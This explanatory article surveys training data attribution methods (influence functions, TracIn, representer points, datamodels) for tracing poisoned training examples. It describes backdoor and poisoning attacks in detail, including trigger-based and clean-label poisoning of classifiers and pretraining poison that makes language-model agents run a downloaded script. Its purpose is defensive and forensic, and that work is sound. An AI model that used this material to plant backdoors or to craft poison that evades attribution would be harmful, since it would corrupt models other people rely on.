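# Influence functions and data attribution for identifying poisoned training examples

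## What does it mean to trace a model's error back to its training data?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each example in a machine learning model's training set contributed to something the trained model does. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, traces the idea to statistics, where it began with the study of how far a single odd data point could pull a fitted line. Researchers now apply it to neural networks to find mislabelled data, put a value on data, and investigate attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training set to make the model go wrong in a way they choose, and the investigator tries to identify those examples.

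In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". A network trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

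In their scenario, a dishonest contractor trains the network, and the customer never sees the doctored pictures. Attribution suits a different victim, a developer who trained the model in-house on data that came partly from strangers. The developer learns that the deployed classifier has misread a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it. They have that photograph, the training set and the trained network, and must find the training pictures that caused the error.

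### How planted examples change a model

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts them at random values and then changes them to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer to a training example is far from the label and low when it is close. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient:

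θ ← θ − η ∇L(z; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, z for a training example (in practice a small batch) and η for the step size.

Every example with a nonzero gradient therefore affects the weights. Training on a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" shifts them towards associating the sticker with that class, and the shifts from many such examples add up. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of the network's later layers that responded only when the sticker was present. But the weights don't record which pictures shaped those neurons, so attribution has to reconstruct the link.

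An attacker who inserts or alters training examples to change a model's behaviour is poisoning the data. The yellow square is a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. Not all poisoning involves a trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) also describes attacks in which the attacker changes nothing after training, and aims, for example, to make the model misclassify one particular unaltered photograph.

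The stop-sign attack has an obvious weakness, which is that anybody who looks at a poisoned picture sees a stop sign with the wrong label. A clean-label attack removes that clue. The labels stay correct, and the attacker alters only the images, often too subtly for a person to notice. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues call feature collision, the attacker would start from a correctly labelled speed-limit sign b and a photograph t that the model is to misread, and search for an image x that minimises

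‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is a network's internal representation of the image. The second term keeps x looking like the original speed-limit sign, with β setting how strictly. The first moves it next to the target in the space where the network separates its classes. After training on enough of these images, the network tends to assign that whole region, target included, to "speed limit".

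### The counterfactual question

To blame a training example for an error is to claim that the model would have behaved differently without it. The direct check is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train again, and compare. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the influence of a training example zᵢ on a query q as

I(zᵢ, q) = L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ)

where θ₋ᵢ are the weights that come out of training without zᵢ. The query is the output under investigation, in this case the photograph of the stickered stop sign paired with the wrong answer, "speed limit". A positive score then means that the wrong answer would have been less likely had zᵢ been absent, so positive scores mark the examples that support the output. The pairing matters. If the investigator labels the photograph "stop" instead, the same poisoned pictures will tend to score negative.

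This definition depends on choices that could be made differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the behaviour being measured, the change made to the example (such as deleting it or giving it more weight) and the way the altered model is produced (full retraining or a brief update). They used a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, which was simple enough to compute the alternatives accurately. Deleting examples gave different rankings from upweighting them, and measuring the query's loss gave different rankings from measuring the model's raw score for a class. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate. Deletion is probably the most relevant change when looking for poisoned examples, because the next step is to delete them.

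Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for all but small training sets. Scoring n examples takes n + 1 training runs, or 8,613 for the original road-sign photographs. One run per example is also too few, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a single draw from a distribution of possible models. If the stop-sign error weakens after a deletion, the cause may be either the deletion or random variation between runs.

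Randomness in training can hide the effect of leaving out a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images and 50 samples of the trained model. The leave-one-out effects had a mean p-value of 0.761, while a stable effect would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) addresses this by averaging the effect over many retrainings, which its appendix calls expected leave-one-out.

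Changing many examples at once should give a stronger signal, but the signal can still be weak. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained networks on random subsets of their training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the variance due to the random seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. Averaging five runs per subset would reduce that ratio to about 0.7. On two language tasks, the ratio was only 0.19 and 0.39 without averaging, so the problem varies a good deal with the model and the data.

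An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution for language models, shows how much compute retraining can require. Measuring the effect of deleting each of 50 text sequences from a training set of only 1,024 took 2,550 training runs of a small language model, because the experiment repeated everything with 50 random seeds. The sequences came from a corpus of 232,585 blocks of text. Applying the same protocol to every block would take about 11.6 million runs, each on more than 200 times as much text.

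Practical methods therefore estimate each example's effect without retraining the model for each one. Influence functions, for instance, use derivatives computed at the final weights. The tracer needs the training data as the model received it, the weights and a query. Some methods also require checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A developer who kept only the final model would have to train again to recover them. An outsider who reaches the model through a web interface typically has only the query.

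### Tracing and filtering

Tracing begins after something has gone wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "poisoning forensics" in *Δ-Influence*. They say the first bad output surfaces either when somebody notices odd behaviour in a deployed system or when the developer's testers provoke it. Filtering happens before anyone has seen an error, so a filter has to recognise poison without knowing what it does.

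Filtering prevents the harm from occurring at all, but poison can look ordinary. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through prose. One of their documents is a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentions in passing that a certain file path goes with a command that downloads and runs a script from the internet. The note has no wrong label or strange string for a filter to catch. They conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. An attribution score is based on a document's effect on the model, so looking innocent does not by itself protect a document from being traced. But tracing requires an error to start from, and a backdoor hides that error. On a standard set of harmless command-line requests, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples.

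*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes language models' training sets as beyond what people can scrutinise, so reading the data to find poisoned examples is impractical for large models. An attacker may also need to contribute very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

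The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

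The figure of 250 documents comes from testing a crude behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues did test this, for the download command. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and file paths served as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts after the later clean training, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With a rare string as the trigger and the same amount of poison, the rate was 10.5%. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the rate to 1.4%, in a single training run. A few hundred documents can therefore be enough, but the figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor.

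### Measuring success

Researchers usually test attribution methods by planting the poison themselves, so that they know which examples the method should flag. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Both depend on the cut-off score, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

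The poison success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model still gives the attacker's output, typically after the developer has removed the flagged examples and retrained. This rate can fall to zero even when recall is low. In one clean-label test in *Δ-Influence*, flagging 19.4% of the poisoned images was enough.

Precision is low mainly because poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a method catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean documents. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, for a precision of about 2.4%.

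| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | about 248 | about 2 | 250 |
| Clean | about 10,000 | about 989,750 | 999,750 |

Precision is about 2.4%, even though the method's AUROC is at least 0.98, close to the perfect score of 1. Real tests have produced similar results, even where poison is much more common. One influence-function method that Li and colleagues tested found all 500 poisoned images among 50,000, but with a precision of 2.9%.

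Whether a precision of 2.4% is useful depends on the developer's goal. The share of poisoned documents is almost 100 times higher in the flagged set than in the corpus, and deleting the whole set removes only 1% of the clean documents, which a large training run can probably do without. Someone who has to read the flagged documents, perhaps to work out who planted the poison, would read about 41 for every poisoned one. Raising precision to 50% would require a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 4,000.

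A million documents is also a small corpus by current standards. If the attacker's contribution stays at 250 documents while the clean data grows, precision at a given false-alarm rate falls almost in proportion to that growth. In the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 2.6 billion clean tokens and about 416,000 poisoned ones, a precision of 0.016%.

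## How does an influence function score a training example?

An influence function uses a single trained model to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. It calculates how the weights would shift if one training example counted for slightly more or less in the training loss, then scales that shift up to predict the effect of removing the example entirely.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. Statisticians already used the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate while leaving out each observation in turn. Jaeckel, in an unpublished 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, replaced the deletion with an infinitesimal change in an observation's weight, which amounts to taking a derivative. Hampel (1974) used the same kind of derivative to study how sensitive the trimmed mean and other estimators are to small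 changes in the data.

The method then spread to regression. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) also covered groups of points, with an example from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Datasets in this work could be as small as 24 observations, so exact answers were practical to compute.

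In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied a formula from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) to modern machine learning. They showed how to compute the formula without building the very large matrix it contains, and tested it on models that break its assumptions.

### Deriving the score

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

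Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new best weights, θ̂_ε, minimise R(θ) + εL(z; θ), and the gradient of that sum must also be zero:

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z; θ̂_ε) = 0

Call the shift in the weights Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂. If ε is small, so is Δ, and each gradient at the new weights is roughly its old value plus its rate of change times Δ:

∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z; θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z; θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around θ̂. The first term is zero. The term containing both ε and Δ is the product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for Δ gives

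Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted shift in the weights is then (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂). By the chain rule, the change in the query's loss is approximately this shift multiplied by the query's own gradient:

score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

As in the leave-one-out definition, a positive score means that z supports the output, but the sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang's basic quantity describes the effect of adding weight to an example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow this convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* and read a positive value as harmful to the prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, flip the sign and pair the query with the label the model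 predicted, even if it is wrong.

### What each part contributes

The training gradient ∇L(z) describes how z pulls on the weights. Its size depends heavily on how badly the model fits z. In logistic regression, a classifier that outputs a probability, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to z's label. This factor is 0.01 for a correctly labelled image whose label the model gives a 99% chance. It is 0.9, or 90 times as large, for a mislabelled image whose label the model gives only a 10% chance. High-loss examples therefore tend to have large scores, whether they support or oppose the output. When Koh and Liang removed this factor from the score for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, many training images with almost no influence appeared to have a lot.

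Poisoned pictures can have low influence scores if the network has learned them so well that their loss is close to zero, because their gradients are then small and the scores shrink with the gradients.

The query gradient ∇L(q) shows which weight changes would alter the output under investigation. A training example can have a large effect on the weights and still score near zero if the query doesn't depend on the weights it affects.

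The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, moving the weights would worsen the fit to many examples, so deleting one example shifts the weights very little. In flat directions, moving the weights barely changes the loss, so the inverse Hessian magnifies the shift.

Without this matrix, the score is the gradient similarity between z and the query, which can mislead. In the digit classifier, pixel values are never negative, so gradient similarity made every training 7 appear to support the classification of a test 7 and every training 1 appear to oppose it. The full score showed that many training 7s made the correct answer less likely.

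### An example by hand

For example, a model with a single parameter θ can be fitted to the data 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each data point z. The best fit is the mean, 2. The gradient for a data point is θ − z, and the second derivative is always 1, so H = 1. The query is a new data point at 0, where the loss is ½ × 2² = 2 and the gradient is 2.

With half squared error as the loss, the constant that best fits the training data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 is their mean, 2. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, so the influence function predicts that deleting the 10 would change the fit by −8/5 = −1.6. The true change is −2, because the remaining data are all zeros. For a query with target 0, the gradient of the loss is 2, so the predicted change in loss is −1.6 × 2 = −3.2. The loss actually falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2.

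| | Delete the 10 | Delete one 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the deleted point | −8 | +2 |
| Predicted change in the fit | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| True change in the fit | −2 | +0.5 |
| Predicted change in the query's loss | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| True change in the query's loss | −2 | +1.125 |

The scores rank the examples correctly. The 10 has a negative score because it pulls the model away from the correct answer, and each 0 has a positive score because it supports that answer. But the sizes are wrong, and the predicted change of −3.2 is impossible because a loss of 2 can't fall by more than 2. Much of that error comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line. Putting the predicted fit of 0.4 into the actual loss function gives a change of −1.92, which is close to the true change.

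The prediction for the fit itself is 20% too small in both columns, because deleting a point also removes its share of the curvature, but the formula still uses the Hessian of all five points. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, and here it does give −8/4 = −2. However, it requires a new Hessian inverse for every deletion. They also found that, for logistic regression on d random features with far more than d² training examples, the influence function's typical error for a single deletion is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic terms.

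*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives a correction for models of this kind that takes less computation. It divides each predicted shift in the weights by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines the model's fit to it. Each of the five points above has a leverage of 0.2, so the predicted shift of −1.6 becomes −1.6/0.8 = −2.

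The correction also explains why influence functions often rank examples correctly while underestimating their effects. If every example has about the same leverage, all the estimates are too small by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but it can change if leverages differ. It did change when Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the effects of removing different groups of images from a cat-versus-dog classifier. When they planted a picture of a car labelled "truck", the ordinary influence function underestimated the effect of removing it, while the rescaled version came much closer. An attacker could exploit this underestimation by planting examples with high leverage, although Rubinstein and Hopkins do not present rescaling as a general defence against poisoning.

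### Computing it for a real model

For a model with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. With n training examples, building the matrix takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³.

An investigator can compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(q) once per query, without computing the whole inverse H⁻¹, and then multiply s with the gradient of each training example to get that example's score. The multiplication step requires a gradient for every training example, so it takes about as much compute as one training pass through the data.

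The methods for finding s rely on Hessian-vector products. The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Subtracting the gradients at two nearby points gives an estimate of it. In 1994, Pearlmutter published a method that computes it exactly, without building H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

Conjugate gradients, a standard solver, recasts the inversion as a minimisation problem. The vector t that minimises

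½tᵀHt − ∇L(q)ᵀt

satisfies Ht = ∇L(q), so it equals s. Each iteration uses every training example, at a cost of order np. An exact solution takes p iterations, but Koh and Liang found that fewer gave a good approximation.

They found a stochastic recursion, often called LiSSA, significantly faster. It extends a fact about ordinary numbers: 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, as long as a lies between 0 and 2. For a = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. The version for matrices starts from r₀ = ∇L(q) and repeats

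rⱼ = ∇L(q) + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. If the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, rⱼ approaches s. The saving comes from replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, which reduces the cost of a step from np to p. Koh and Liang averaged r repeats of t steps each, for a total cost of order np + rtp including the final pass over the training data.

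Flat directions slow the recursion down. With a = 0.01, the sum should approach 100, but it is only about 63 after 100 terms. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, report that the method can need thousands of iterations and is hard to tune. Its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across their four test datasets. Adjusting each step with an easily computed approximation of the Hessian, of the kind researchers use on large language models, reduced the number of iterations to fewer than 200 in most cases.

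Computing influence scores can be slow even for a modest model. Han and colleagues trained the last four layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, on 10,000 examples. Scoring those examples for one query took about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

### Damping

A neural network's loss is completely flat in some parameter directions, so its Hessian H has no inverse. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, because training stopped before it reached a minimum. Damping adds a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, which changes the multiplier for a direction with curvature h from 1/h to 1/(h + λ). With λ = 0.01, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.99 for a direction with curvature 1, and from 10,000 to about 99 for a direction with curvature 0.0001.

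If the Hessian has negative curvatures, λ must be large enough to outweigh them. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore recommend replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values. That matrix has no negative curvatures, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

Damping also changes what the score means. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes damping as the standard practical remedy for Hessians without an inverse, and derives the damped formula, to leading order, from a distribution of models held close to the trained weights. In that derivation, λ sets how strongly the models are held there. The larger λ is, the less the score reflects a model whose weights can change as freely as they would in retraining.

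Stopping the recursion early has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps of size α adds about 1/(αJ) to the damping. When they discarded the flatter directions on two image datasets, the scores agreed less well with actual retraining. λ and the number of steps can therefore affect which examples rank highest, and an investigator tracing a real error usually has no retraining results for tuning either one.

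### What the derivation assumes

The formula assumes a strictly convex training loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition. A neural network's loss is not strictly convex, so retraining may lead to a different minimum that the curvature around the old weights does not describe.

The derivation also assumes that training has converged, since it sets ∇R(θ̂) to zero. Koh and Liang show that stopping somewhat early may do little harm to the ranking. Near a minimum, the leftover gradient shifts the weights in the same way whichever example is upweighted, so it changes every score by the same amount.

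The deletion must also be a small change. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) proves, under conditions that include a well-behaved Hessian, that the error in the predicted weights is at most a constant times the square of the size of the change. Deleting one document among millions is a small change, but attackers usually plant many examples. In the example with five numbers, the formula predicts that deleting two of the zeros will move the fit by 0.8, but the fit moves by 1.33. The prediction is 40% too low, compared with 20% when one zero is deleted.

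Finally, the loss must have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting training examples. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

### The 2017 tests

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions on a model that meets the assumptions. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value, they deleted the image, retrained the model, and measured the change in the test image's loss. The predicted changes closely matched the measured ones, both with conjugate gradients and with ten repeats of 5,000 steps of the recursion. Predictions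 from a single repeat were noisier but still identified the most influential images.

They then tried a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters, trained for 500,000 iterations on a tenth of the data. It had not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvatures, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

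That result is encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. The network was tiny even for 2017, and each retraining run started from the trained weights and lasted 30,000 steps. Starting from fresh random weights would have added the run-to-run variation that makes leave-one-out effects hard to measure. Later tests on larger networks gave much less consistent results.

In the hospital case, which is closer to an investigation, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

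Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and scored every training patient. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. When scored using the correct label, the three readmitted children, who caused the error, had strongly negative scores, while the fourth, who counted against it, had a strongly positive score.

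This is close to the best case for influence functions. The model was convex, and only four training patients had the feature behind the mistake, so the other 20,000 did little to constrain that feature's weight. A backdoor supported by hundreds of similar examples is a harder case, because deleting any one of them leaves the rest in place.

An attacker can use the same mathematics to poison training images. Koh and Liang differentiated the score with respect to a training image's pixels, which shows how to alter the image to raise the loss on a chosen test photograph. They attacked a dog-versus-fish classifier in which only the final layer was retrained, on 1,800 images. When they targeted the 591 correctly classified test images one at a time, changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see flipped 335 of the predictions. Changing ten training images per target flipped all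 but one. The alterations moved the training images in directions where the rest of the data varied little, which are the flat directions that the inverse Hessian magnifies.

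## How do methods based on the training run or on repeated retraining work?

An influence function uses only the final weights, and its derivation assumes that training reached a minimum. Two other approaches drop that assumption. One follows the training run and credits each example with the changes it caused along the way. The other trains many models on different subsets of the data and compares their behavior.

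### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the best-known method of the first kind, TracIn. Suppose that training uses one example per step. Each step moves the weights, which changes the loss on the query. The idealised TracIn score of a training example z adds up those changes over every step t that used z:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ [L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁)]

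A positive score means that training on z lowered the query's loss, so z supports the output. Each training step uses exactly one example, so the scores of all the examples add up to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run.

Computing this sum directly means measuring the query's loss at every training step, and a developer who is tracing an error learns of the query only after training has finished. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate each change. A step shifts the weights by −η∇L(z; θₜ), and for a small shift the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the shift:

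L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁) ≈ η ∇L(q; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

This is gradient similarity multiplied by the step size.

In the one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − z)², suppose θ has reached 1, the next training example is the 10, and the step size η is 0.01. The training gradient is 1 − 10 = −9, so the step moves θ to 1.09. For a query with target 0, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.594, so the 10's score for this step is −0.094. The approximation gives 0.01 × 1 × (−9) = −0.09. It is less accurate with a step size of 0.1, giving −0.9 when the true score is −1.305. For a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues compared the approximation with the real change in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

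Real training runs process examples in batches, so the formula has to divide each step among the examples in the batch. TracIn gives each of the b examples 1/b of the step size times its own gradient similarity. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the idealised definition, which assumes single-example batches and plain gradient descent, is unrealistic. Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which also rescale each step, so the formula needs a matching correction.

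Even the approximation needs the weights at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ and scores every training example at each of them:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ)

The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, so it ignores the order of the data. It requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint. To keep this manageable for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints, computed gradients for the last layer only, and compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers.

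The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients shrink, and in the digit classifier a checkpoint from the middle of the run agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final one did. The choice also affects which examples are found. When Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10 and looked for the bad labels, they found more deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more trucks with the one from epoch 150. An investigator doesn't know when a model learned its backdoor, so it is safer to spread the checkpoints over the part of the run where the loss was still falling.

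TracIn has a clear advantage over leave-one-out scores when a training set contains many copies of a poisoned picture. Each copy's leave-one-out effect is close to zero, but TracIn still attributes to each copy the training steps it caused.

But TracIn's score describes what happened during training, not what would have happened without the example. These differ because later steps can undo earlier ones. In the one-parameter model with a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks any earlier displacement of θ by 10%, so only 12% of it is left after 20 more steps, but TracIn counts the original displacement in full. TracIn also shares the weakness of influence functions on examples the model has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this weakness a "low-loss penalty" in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

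### Representer points

An older method looks only at a network's last layer. That layer takes a list of features f, which the earlier layers compute from the image, and multiplies it by a set of weights to get a score for each class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, refit this layer with a penalty λ on the squared size of its weights until the gradient is zero. At that point the layer's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features, and the score of a class on the query splits exactly into one term per training example:

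class score(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_q), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L(zᵢ)/∂(class score of zᵢ)

An example contributes a lot if the model fits it poorly, which makes αᵢ large, and if its features resemble the query's. For the class "speed limit", positive terms support the wrong answer.

The method is fast. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to refit the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per query, compared with 267 seconds per query for influence functions. However, the method treats everything below the last layer as fixed. If the earlier layers have learned to detect a yellow sticker, the decomposition can show which training pictures share that feature with the query, but not which pictures caused the network to learn it. Pruthi and colleagues add that refitting produces a slightly different model from the one under investigation, so the explanation may not apply to the original.

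### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) treated training as a black box that takes a set of examples and returns a prediction on the query. They fitted a simple formula to predict that output from the choice of examples.

The procedure begins by drawing m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing, say, half of the examples. The experimenter trains a new model on each subset and records its output on the query, f(q; Sᵢ). A linear regression then predicts the output from a list 1_S, which has a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every example left out:

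minimise over w: (1/m) Σᵢ (w · 1_Sᵢ − f(q; Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁

The fitted w contains one score per training example. The last term penalises the sum of the scores' absolute values, which pushes most scores to exactly zero. This penalty reflects the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training data.

With a training set of only three pictures, A, B and C, the scores can be worked out by hand. Suppose that the model's output is 5 after training on A and B, 1 after training on A and C, and 2 after training on B and C. Without the penalty, the only scores that fit all three results are 2 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C. The three runs together determine the effect of each picture, even though no run isolated a single one. Real datamodels have tens of thousands of unknowns and noisy outputs, so they need far more runs.

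Ilyas and colleagues used the margin as the output, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Poisoned pictures would then have negative weights, since they push the model away from the correct answer. An investigator could instead record the margin of the wrong answer, and positive weights would then mark the pictures that support the error.

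The obvious drawback is the number of models required. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets. They also tried other subset sizes, including 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets, and trained about four million networks in total, counting those for a second dataset of satellite images. Each half-size run took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics card, so a machine with eight of these cards could train 40,000 models a day, or all 300,000 in seven and a half days. The same models can be used for any number of queries, though, because the experimenter can record every query's output from each model.

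On new random subsets, the correlation between the predicted margin and the true margin, averaged over 100 retrained models, was above 0.99. The penalty was important for this accuracy, since a regression without it on all 300,000 models predicted worse than one with a well-tuned penalty on 10,000.

An investigator wants to delete specific examples rather than random halves of the data, so the more relevant test removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images. Predicted and true effects still had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10. The scores also showed that some predictions depend on very little data. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images made the average retrained model misclassify the image. Mislabelling training images was even more effective, and 35 well-chosen ones were enough to cause misclassification for half of the test set.

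A datamodel describes the average result of a training procedure over random seeds. The developer with the stop-sign error has one particular network, so if part of the error comes from an unlucky seed, the datamodel cannot explain that part.

### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also gave the field a standard test. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, observed that nearly all attribution methods treat the influence of a group as the sum of its members' scores. Any such method therefore makes a prediction about retraining. For a subset S, the predicted output is the sum of the scores τᵢ of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, compares these sums with reality:

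LDS = rank correlation, over random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, between Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} τᵢ and f(q; Sⱼ)

The evaluator averages this over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means its predictions were no better than guesses. Because the score uses only ranks, a method that gets every effect wrong by the same factor can still reach 1. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each, so testing a method on one dataset took 500 training runs.

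Randomness in training lowers the score of even a perfect method. According to Vary and colleagues, when R runs are averaged per subset, this randomness multiplies the ordinary correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance from the random seed divided by the variance from the choice of subset. On CIFAR-10, where λ is 3.43, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would score only about 0.77 with five runs per subset and about 0.47 with one. Published scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

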